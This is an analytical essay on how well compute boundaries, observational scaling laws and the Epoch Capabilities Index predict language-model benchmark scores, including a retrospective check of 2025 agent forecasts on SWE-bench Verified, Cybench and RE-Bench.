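$$\text{logit}(q) = \alpha + \beta x + \phi(t) + \delta g(t) + \theta x g(t)$$

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, $x$ is the logarithm of the parameter count, $t$ is the release date, and $\phi(t)$ is a smooth trend over time. The function $g(t)$ switches from 0 to 1 in March 2025, so the last term lets the effect of size change then. The two 13B figures come from the first and last dates in the data, where the least data constrains the trend. They support a large rise, but I would not rely on the exact 94% figure.

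Among leaderboard models of the same size, the MATH boundary rose at first and then levelled off, so much of the estimated rise must have come before mid-2024 or after March 2025.

The same equation estimates how much size still matters. After March 2025, the same proportional increase in size adds nearly three times as many points to a 13B model's boundary on MMLU-Pro as on MATH. The size coefficient is higher for MATH (0.76, against 0.47 for MMLU-Pro), but the coefficients are on the logit scale, where a step near 94%, the 13B boundary on MATH, is worth far fewer points than a step near 52%, the boundary on MMLU-Pro. Small models have come close to the top score on MATH, while larger ones keep a clear lead on general knowledge.

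### What a compute boundary can't predict

A boundary is a ceiling, and an individual model can score anywhere below it, so compute predicts a single model's score poorly. When Zhang and colleagues ordered official base models by compute, the next larger model scored lower 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the benchmark. For the post-trained boundary, the rate was 5% or 6%. Compute therefore predicts the score developers can eventually get from a base model much better than it predicts the base model's score on release. The comparison somewhat favors the boundary, because the top score in a large group of models varies less than a single model's score.

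The three leaderboard tests also stay within the compute range of the older models, which reaches at most about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama-3.1-405B used roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than four times as many. The results therefore don't show whether the sigmoid would have predicted the largest open models of 2024. Each test also covers only one period ahead.

The boundary also depends on which models people submit. If hobbyists upload many weak versions of a popular base model, the top-2% line at that level of compute falls, even though the best models haven't got worse. If a strong family is rare in the data, the true ceiling may be higher than the estimate. Both problems can arise without any change in training methods, and coverage error doesn't distinguish them from real progress or leaked test questions.

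Updating a boundary takes fairly little computation. Zhang and colleagues designed a procedure that picks the most informative models to test, spread across the range of compute. It recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the computation needed for full testing, assuming that computation is proportional to model size. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough. Zhang and colleagues also released their code and scores, so other researchers can repeat the temporal tests or try a different smoothing setting.

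### Do the capability components rise with compute?

Zhang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the six leaderboard benchmarks and fitted boundaries to the components in the same way as to the scores. The first three components explained about 95% of the variation, close to the 97% that Ruan and colleagues had found with eight other benchmarks and far fewer models. Only the first component rose clearly with compute, while the boundaries for the second and third were almost flat.

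This supports using PC-1 as a general measure of ability, as Pimpale and colleagues did. The flat boundaries are harder to interpret because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing PC-2 would swap its top and bottom 2%, and the boundary for the new top 2% might look different.

The drift on MATH suggests that formulas for predicting one benchmark from others may become less accurate over time. If the best MATH scores at a given compute rise while the best GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR scores stay the same, the relation between the benchmarks has changed, and a formula fitted on models from early 2024 would tend to predict MATH scores that are too low for newer models. The boundaries can't confirm this directly, because the best model on MATH may not be the best on GPQA.

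The older version of the leaderboard shows a different problem. Its six benchmarks (ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande) are all among the eight inputs to the formulas registered in May 2024. Zhang and colleagues also divided that leaderboard into four periods. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first and second periods, and by the third, scores on all six benchmarks had stopped improving. Models with more compute then had little or no advantage, except on MMLU. They attribute this to the age of the benchmarks or severe contamination. Five of the eight inputs no longer separate strong tuned models from weaker ones, so they would give formulas that rely on them less and less information about each new generation.

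## Do the fits carry over to closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5?

The fits carry over roughly, as far as anyone has tested them. Formulas fitted on weaker models predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks well, but a fit that excluded more of the strong models predicted scores that were too low. Ruan and colleagues have published no result for these formulas on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best evidence on those two models comes from an Epoch AI index. Its method's predictions of unseen scores are typically off by about 10 points, and they are too low for some Claude models on coding and agent tasks.

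### What outsiders can measure

Developers of closed models sell access to them but keep their parameters private. Compute data are therefore much more limited for closed models than for open ones, especially for recent releases, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Even a good estimate of a model's training compute can mislead about its capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Within the Llama families studied in the paper, a fivefold cut in compute goes with a drop of about 0.27 on its capability scale, or half a year of progress at the frontier, but GPT-5 scored 0.14 higher than Grok 4.

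The component formulas avoid this problem because their inputs are benchmark scores, but those scores are harder to compare for closed models, because most of them come from the developers' own documents. The effect is clearest on ARC-C:

| Input benchmark | GPT-3.5 (closed) | DeepSeek 67B Chat (open) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HellaSwag | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Winogrande | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ARC-C | 0.85 | 0.68 |

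The two models are level on three benchmarks but 17 points apart on the fourth, ARC-C. The gap could reflect a real difference in ability, but it more likely comes from asking the questions differently. For a model near GPT-4's level, 17 extra points on ARC-C raise the AgentBench forecast by about 3 points.

Claude 2 has no HellaSwag or Winogrande scores, so the procedure estimates them. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 have the same input scores except on HumanEval, which Ruan and colleagues ran themselves.

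Developers might also train towards the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked this by estimating each model's ability twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers report and once from ten that they don't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps of that size, so the difference is not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a modest effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

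### The agent tests with GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out

For the agent tests, Ruan and colleagues used the overall score on AgentBench, which is a weighted average across its tasks, and the average success rate on AgentBoard. They rescaled both to run from 0 to 1.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses separate components for instruction-tuned models, with the same seven inputs for each agent benchmark. The first three components explained 98.6% of the variation, slightly more than for base models. With the top 10% of models held out, the curves accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

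These fits use few models. The paper lists 27 instruction-tuned models across both benchmarks. If the 10% left out of the fits came to two models on AgentBench and one on AgentBoard, the fits used roughly 20 and 10 models, respectively, to estimate five numbers each. Accuracy also depended on the number of components, and two or three worked best on the agent tasks.

Claude 2 was a fairly easy test, and only GPT-4 required a real extrapolation. For any plausible values of Claude 2's missing scores, the registered formula predicts an AgentBench score between 0.22 and 0.25, close to the 0.21 to 0.24 it gives GPT-3.5, which was in the fit.

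In a later check, Ruan and colleagues held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench instead. The curve followed the general trend but underestimated the strongest models. This split probably moved GPT-3.5 and an older Claude into the test set, which would have left almost no closed models in the fit. The earlier fit's success on GPT-4 may therefore have depended on including a few closed models.

The underestimate may come from an advantage closed models had at agent tasks, such as more careful tuning, that the seven inputs did not fully capture. With so few models, a slightly wrong slope would produce the same pattern. The ARC-C problem is an unlikely cause because ARC-C has a positive weight in the registered formula, so inflated scores raise the forecasts for closed models.

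### GPT-4 in the registered formulas

The table shows the results of applying both registered agent formulas to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The paper's list of inputs doesn't include this model's GSM8K score, so the calculation uses an assumed score of 0.90.

| Input benchmark | GPT-4 score | AgentBench weight | Product | AgentBoard weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.864 | 2.34 | 2.022 | −0.10 | −0.086 |
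| ARC-C | 0.963 | 0.82 | 0.790 | −0.31 | −0.299 |
| HellaSwag | 0.953 | 0.32 | 0.305 | −0.55 | −0.524 |
| Winogrande | 0.875 | 0.54 | 0.473 | 0.14 | 0.123 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.60 | 0.354 | 0.56 | 0.330 |
| GSM8K | 0.90 (assumed) | −0.42 | −0.378 | 2.28 | 2.052 |
| HumanEval | 0.872 | 2.63 | 2.293 | 3.36 | 2.930 |
| Constant | | | −6.370 | | −5.060 |
| Sum | | | −0.51 | | −0.53 |

Here $h$ is 0.99 for AgentBench and 0.97 for AgentBoard, so the forecasts are

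$$0.01 + 0.99\,\sigma(-0.51) \approx 0.38 \qquad\qquad 0.03 + 0.97\,\sigma(-0.53) \approx 0.39$$

The assumed GSM8K value hardly affects the AgentBench forecast, which stays between 0.37 and 0.39 for any value from 0.85 to 1.0. On AgentBoard, the same range gives forecasts from 0.36 to 0.44.

Ruan and colleagues plot GPT-4's actual scores but do not give the numbers, so the claim of accuracy rests on the plots. To compare 0.38 with the AgentBench leaderboard, a reader would first have to rescale the leaderboard score in the same way.

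The GSM8K weights are another sign that individual weights mean little. A higher GSM8K score lowers the forecast on AgentBench, but GSM8K is the second most important input on AgentBoard. However, both formulas give HumanEval the largest weight, which supports Ruan and colleagues' interpretation that programming ability matters most for these agent tasks.

With the chat version of Llama-2 as the reference, GPT-4's inputs are equivalent to about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute in the AgentBench fit, or 120 times the training compute of Llama-2 70B. In the AgentBoard fit, they are equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

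### A perfect score on every input still predicts only about 60%

If a model answered every question correctly on all seven inputs, the weights for AgentBench would add up to 6.83 and those for AgentBoard to 5.38. The forecasts would be

$$0.01 + 0.99\,\sigma(6.83 - 6.37) \approx 0.62 \qquad\qquad 0.03 + 0.97\,\sigma(5.38 - 5.06) \approx 0.59$$

The AgentBench formula can't forecast more than about 0.62 for any realistic model, because no input score can exceed 100%. GSM8K has a negative weight, so a model that scored zero on it and 100% on every other input would get a forecast of 0.71, but that combination is implausible.

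The practical limit is lower still, because some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the answer key, which keeps even an excellent model below 100%. If a model scored 95% on every input benchmark, the formulas would forecast about 0.53 on both agent benchmarks.

The version of the formula that uses compute has no such limit. It forecasts that a Llama-2-Chat model trained with 10²⁸ operations would score 82% on AgentBench. But perfect scores on the input benchmarks correspond to only 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the version that uses those scores can't reach the upper part of the curve.

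GPT-4 was already fairly close to the limit in 2023. On AgentBench, a quarter of its remaining room for improvement comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which has little to do with acting in an environment. A model could become a much better agent without improving on these seven benchmarks, and the formula would predict almost none of the gain.

### What the formulas imply for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

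A proper test would need all seven input scores and an agent score for the same version of each model, measured with the prompts and scoring rules that Ruan and colleagues used. Their paper does not include these results for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The limit still allows a rough forecast. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do at least as well as the 2023 version of GPT-4 on every input, the AgentBench formula predicts a score between about 0.37 and 0.63 for each. An actual score above that range, on the same rescaled measure, would show that the formula's prediction is too low, whatever the exact inputs. A score inside the range would be weak evidence either way, because we would need precise inputs to tell a good forecast from one that was off by 15 points.

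The range also makes it hard for the formula to separate the two models. Suppose both match GPT-4 on six inputs, but one scores 90% on HumanEval and the other 95%. The formula then forecasts 0.40 and 0.43, a difference within the noise of HumanEval.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines incomplete scores

Harder benchmarks could replace the old inputs, but the formulas registered in 2024 need a nearly complete table of scores, and developers and testers seldom run every model on the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was designed to work when most scores are missing.

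Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the possible entries. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Each model $m$ has one capability number $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

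A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises from there. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors, with a small penalty on large values.

If GPT-4 has been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, its two scores show how much harder the newer one is. This overlap lets us put a model tested only on newer benchmarks on the same scale as a model tested only on old ones.

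Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of Winogrande to 0 and its slope to 1. For convenience, Epoch AI rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The result is close to an observational scaling law with a single component. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that converts an index value into an expected score. Like PC-1, the curve applies to both closed and open models and needs no compute figure.

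On the original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. The table shows the equation's predictions for an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3.

| Model | Estimated capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 48% |
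| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 70% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 88% |

GPT-4o and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score within about 3 points of each other on this benchmark, whether it tested mathematics, coding or anything else.

### How well does one number predict an unseen score?

Ho and colleagues split the scores into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The mean squared error was 0.0098, an RMSE of about 10 points. Predicting the average score every time would have missed by about 27 points, so one number per model captures most of the variation.

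The same table reports AIC, a measure of fit, which implies an error of about 7 points on the scores used for fitting. Errors on held-out scores are usually larger, and the gap here is moderate for a model that estimates 253 numbers from 1,324 scores. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% gave almost the same held-out error, 9.7 points.

The holdout is random, so it shows that the method can fill in a missing table entry for an existing model, including a closed one, but not how well the curves would predict a model released a year later.

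The 10-point error is larger than the 7 points that Pimpale and colleagues found for PC-1, but the prediction task was harder. Their scores all came from one leaderboard with one set-up, whereas the Epoch data include video questions, computer use and creative writing, and many of the scores come from outside sources that used different prompts and tools.

Epoch AI also reports that the benchmarks' correlations with the index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are inflated because each benchmark helps to determine the index it is compared with. For the benchmark with the lowest correlation, the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

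A more independent test used time horizons from METR, which measures the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete, judged by how long they take a human. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and used it to predict the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the held-out models, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

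This is good evidence that a general score helps predict agent ability in closed models. But it rests on perhaps ten held-out models, and their wide range of ability makes a high figure easier to get. SWE-bench Verified was a worse predictor than guessing the average, even though its tasks, like METR's, involve software.

Nearly all the early scores on a new, difficult benchmark lie on the flat start of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, its predictions for stronger models would be too low.

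### Claude models do better on agent tasks than their general score implies

The prediction errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that the curve predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

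Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate analysis of nearly the same data, looked for the pattern directly. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, estimated missing scores from each model's nearest neighbours, and ran a principal component analysis. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and explained about half the variation, well below the 80% that PC-1 explained in the data behind the registered formulas.

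The largest weights in the second component were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks done by an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building in a factory game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physics questions about images | −0.28 |
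| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

The component is high for models that are better at agent tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to their general level. The five models with the highest values are all from Anthropic, including both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, including the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

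One general score is therefore clearly not enough to distinguish GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their general scores are close, so a single curve predicts nearly the same result for both on an office or desktop task. The second component implies that Claude should score higher on such tasks and GPT-4o on video questions, but the analysis does not include an estimate of the difference in points.

Epoch AI compared the sizes of the components with those in random data of the same shape and found that the second component was only borderline significant. Many entries in the table were also estimates, and a model's nearest neighbours are often from the same developer, which could exaggerate how alike a developer's models are. The pattern is still more credible than a borderline result alone, because all ten extreme models sorted by developer even though the analysis contained no information about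 who made them.

The analysis offers two explanations for why general ability dominates benchmark scores. One is that a single ability governs most tasks, so improving it raises scores across them. The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Claude's profile gives some support to the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

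If one ability governs most tasks, a formula fitted on one developer's models should work for another's. But if developers improve each ability separately, the formula's weights reflect what developers were working on when the data were collected, and a change in their priorities would make it less accurate. A forecaster could correct for this by adding a term for each developer, much as Sloth uses one small model to estimate how efficient a whole family is.

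Researchers disagree about how many components are needed to describe language models' capabilities, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the original index with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, also test whether old fits still apply. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in frontier capability from September 2024, a starting date they chose to make the forecast look as bad as possible, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year. All the models that set new records after that date were reasoning models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

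That miss concerns how fast general capability rose. There is less evidence on whether the relation between benchmarks also changed. The second component does not separate models that can reason at length (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4) from those that cannot (GPT-4o and the early Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Both GPT models are at the low end, and both Claude models are at the high end. This suggests that the developer affects a model's profile more than reasoning does, at least on the benchmarks in the data.

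The choice of benchmarks could still inflate the scores of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. On their scale, o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16, while GPT-4.5, a later model without reasoning training, scores 2.09. If a general score depends heavily on mathematics, it would tend to overpredict how well a model like o1-mini does on tests of factual knowledge or writing.

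Reasoning models also complicate the inputs, because a model's score can depend on how long its user lets it think. Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI both keep the best score when several settings are available. A model's input scores may then come from long reasoning and its target score from a short run, or the reverse. The model would look worse than forecast in the first case and better in the second, even if the relation between the benchmarks had not changed.

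## How did the agent forecasts made in early 2025 for January 2026 turn out?

The forecasts were mostly too low. Pimpale and colleagues published five in February 2025, and by the end of that year the best models had clearly exceeded three of them and almost certainly a fourth. The fifth, for the best coding agents, was about 6 points too high. Most of the error seems to come from the first step of the method, because users' ratings of the best models rose faster than forecast.

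### The benchmarks and the 17 models

Pimpale and colleagues forecast Arena ratings from release dates and then scores from ratings, the route that had come second in their backtest. They applied it to three agent benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent edits the code, and hidden tests decide whether it fixed the bug.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, in which the agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a secret string.
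- RE-Bench, from METR, has seven machine learning research tasks, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts, so a model can score above 1.

The forecasters ran 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Every model had the same simple tools: a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The best scores were 34% on SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI's o1) and 20% on Cybench (the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight of the models.

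The low-elicitation forecast uses only these results. The high-elicitation forecast adds the best scores from public leaderboards, where teams had built much more elaborate software around the models. RE-Bench has no high-elicitation forecast because nobody had published such scores.

For SWE-bench Verified, the paper's abstract and results section give 54% and 87%, but its summary of contributions gives 55% and 85%. The table below uses the first pair, and the choice doesn't change any verdict.

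### Forecasts and outcomes

| Forecast | January 2026 forecast | Best published result, end of 2025 | Residual | Within error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple setup | 54% | about 74% | +20 points | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, best public setup | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points | Yes |
| Cybench, simple setup | 55% | no exact match, at most about 82% | up to +27 points | Probably not |
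| Cybench, best public setup | 66% | 82% | +16 points | No |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks | +0.40 | No |

The allowed error is 9.5 points, which is the method's RMSE in its own backtest. For RE-Bench, whose curve has a maximum of 1.67, the equivalent is about 0.16. The outcomes for the best public setups and for RE-Bench come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which resolved a public forecasting survey on the same benchmarks.

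**SWE-bench Verified.** The Bash Only track, run by the benchmark's maintainers, is the closest match to the simple setup. According to SWE-bench, its agent gets a command line and a plain loop of reasoning and acting, which is slightly less than Pimpale and colleagues provided. FAR.AI's review *AI in 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached 74% in late 2025. It doesn't name the track, but the figure probably comes from Bash Only because it is lower than the year's best score. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard that runs one shared agent on a subset of the problems, gives a similar 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 on that leaderboard differed by 14 points, so small gaps between its scores mean little.

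**Cybench.** The 82% comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and is the average single-attempt success rate over 39 of the 40 tasks. Pimpale and colleagues must have used all 40, because their scores are all multiples of 1/40. Including the missing task would put Anthropic's result between 80% and 82.5%. Anthropic's agent also had professional hacking tools, so it matches the high-elicitation forecast better than the simple one.

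The choice of tasks matters more in later figures. *Cybench*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 89% on 35 tasks. That is about 31 tasks solved, compared with about 32 of 39 before, so the smaller set probably leaves out tasks that the model mostly failed. Comparing the forecast with the 89% score would have increased the forecast error by 7 points, even though the model had not changed.

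The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and Anthropic reported 76.5% with ten.

The RE-Bench score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's, and it is the least comparable of the outcomes. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others. Google used the best attempt on every task except one, for which it used the average because the agent can't see its own score.

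Pimpale and colleagues took their scores from METR without knowing the details of the agent. Their table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 0.51, while Epoch AI puts the same model's score at 0.61 at the end of 2024. If the gap came entirely from how each group combined runs, a forecast of 0.73 would be about 0.87 on the scale used for the outcome, and the miss would shrink from 0.40 to about 0.26, which is still outside the allowed error. The miss could also be larger, because Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had published a score for them.

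### Were the curves better than guessing?

Two baselines are useful for judging the forecasts. One assumes no progress after early 2025. The other is the median answer from the survey's 421 respondents, most of them junior AI professionals.

| Benchmark | Score already reached | Curve | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best setup | 62% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, best setup | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
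| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curves beat the assumption of no progress on all three benchmarks, but only narrowly on RE-Bench. They did about as well as the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much worse on RE-Bench.

The comparison slightly favours the survey because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a claimed 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while the newest model in the curve was o1. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the o3 score came from the best of five attempts, which didn't qualify for the survey, but respondents could still see the score.

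The curve and the survey were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too high on SWE-bench Verified. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Since forecasts made by different methods were all too high, the last fifth of SWE-bench Verified was probably harder than its trend implied.

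### Did ratings rise faster, or did models score higher for their rating?

The paper prints ratings, dates and scores for its models, which is enough to redo both steps of the simple-setup forecasts. Seven models in the table had a higher Arena rating than everything before them. A straight line through those seven gives

$$R(t) \approx 1247 + 77\,(t - 2024)$$

where $R$ is the rating of the best model and $t$ is the date in years. For January 2026 that is about 1,400. Fitting the second step to all the models that have a rating gives

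$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SWE-bench Verified} &\approx \sigma(1.30u - 1.54)\\
\text{Cybench} &\approx \sigma(1.85u - 2.22)\\
\text{RE-Bench} &\approx 1.67\,\sigma(0.88u - 1.39)
\end{aligned}
\qquad u = \frac{R - 1270}{100}$$

At a rating of 1,400, the reconstructed curves give 54%, 55% and 0.73, the same as the published forecasts. The reconstruction is therefore probably very close to Pimpale and colleagues' method, and it shows what the curves would have predicted if the ratings had been right.

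Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, published in November 2025, put Gemini 3 Pro's Arena rating at 1,501, about 110 points above the line for that date.

| Curve | Score at 1,400 (the forecast) | Score at 1,450 | Score at 1,501 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple setup | 54% | 69% | 81% | about 74% |
| Cybench, simple setup | 55% | 75% | 89% | up to 82% |
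| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

If the 2025 rating is on the same scale as the older ones, the first step accounts for the whole error. With the correct rating, the SWE-bench Verified curve would have been 7 points too high and the RE-Bench curve almost exact. The Cybench row is weaker evidence because its result comes from Claude Opus 4.5, whose rating may have been different. Claude models also tend to score above this kind of curve. In the data used for the fit, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 10 and 13 points above the SWE-bench curve.

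The main uncertainty is whether the Arena's rating scale stayed the same during 2025, because the pool of rated models changes over time. If the scale drifted upward by 50 points, Gemini 3 Pro's rating would equal about 1,450 on the old scale, and about a quarter of the miss on SWE-bench Verified would remain unexplained. Checking whether o1 was still rated near 1,335 in the Arena's late-2025 table could settle this.

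Independent evidence points to a faster rise in general ability than before. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues, which doesn't use Arena votes, also ran slightly ahead of its earlier trend. This miss was smaller than the one here, which suggests that some of the 110 points are drift.

The line from date to rating was also sensitive to individual models. The table gives two OpenAI models earlier dates than the versions tested, listing the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo under November 2023 and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 under March 2022. GPT-3.5 strongly affects the slope because it has by far the lowest rating of the seven and a much earlier date than the others. With GPT-4 Turbo dated to April 2024 and GPT-3.5 removed, the line through the best model at each date rises by about 110 points a year and reaches roughly 1,450 in January 2026. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified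 would then have been 69%, within error of the outcome. This choice is made with hindsight and leaves only ten months of data, but it shows how much a forecast about a year ahead can depend on one or two old models.

### The warning about inference-time compute

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models use a lot of it. Most of the forecasts that missed were too conservative, which is consistent with the warning.

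In December 2025 results from SWE-rebench, a leaderboard of similar coding tasks, high-effort reasoning nearly doubled the share of problems that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B solved.

It is less clear whether reasoning training raised models' ratings or made them better agents than their ratings implied. If it made them better agents, o1 should have been above the curve in the original data. But on SWE-bench Verified, o1 is within a point of the refitted curve, and the smaller o1-mini is 7 points below it. Reasoning training more likely raised the ratings themselves. Between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro eleven months later, the top rating in these sources rose by 166 points, more than twice as fast as forecast. However, the original data include only these two reasoning models, and later ones may have behaved differently.

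### Why the one good forecast was partly luck

The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was within its margin of error, as the best agents reached 80.9%, but it relied on the same ratings that were too low elsewhere. Higher ratings would have pushed the forecast above 87%, further from the actual score. The step that converted ratings into scores therefore gave scores that were too high, which partly cancelled the error in the ratings.

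The score step was too high because elaborate software stopped helping as much as it had in 2024. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap between the simple tools and the best public system had been 29 points. The forecasts put the gap at 33 points for January 2026, but the actual gap between the Bash Only track and the best published score was about 7 points. The high-elicitation curve mixed simple runs with leaderboard runs, so it could not separate better models from better software, and part of the apparent effect of a higher rating came from other teams' work on their agents.

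Tests on a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, suggest that the strongest models gain less from better tools, though not in every case. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a plain command-line agent with OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex:

| Model | Plain agent | Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12 points |
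| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 15 points |

GPT-5, an older and larger model, gained 25 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% with the plain agent, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic reported. Some of these gaps may reflect how closely a developer trained its model for its own tools, which no forecast based on ratings could account for.

Changes to a leaderboard's testing setup can also change the scores of the same models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that a major upgrade to its agent and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Checking the January 2026 forecast against Epoch AI's current chart therefore means comparing it with results from a stronger setup than the one in use at the time.

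### When did scores cross the thresholds?

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast the dates on which models would pass fixed scores. They gave the 95% intervals only for some of these.

| Threshold | Forecast date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, best setup | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Between January and September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, simple setup | January 2028 | | By September 2026 |
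| Cybench 90%, best setup | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Probably February 2026 |
| RE-Bench 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | November 2025, on five of seven tasks |

The least accurate of these forecasts was the date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple setup. The forecast put this at least 16 months after 1 September 2026, when Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard already had Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the minimal agent from the Bash Only track, and two other models above 96%.

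Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 Cybench tasks in Anthropic's set on every attempt. It was released in February 2026, two months before the start of the interval. Anthropic's set omits five of the benchmark's 40 tasks, so the model's full score could be as low as 87.5%, and it may not have passed 90%. Anthropic now treats the benchmark as saturated.

The RE-Bench date falls inside its interval, but an interval almost eight years wide would have contained most outcomes.

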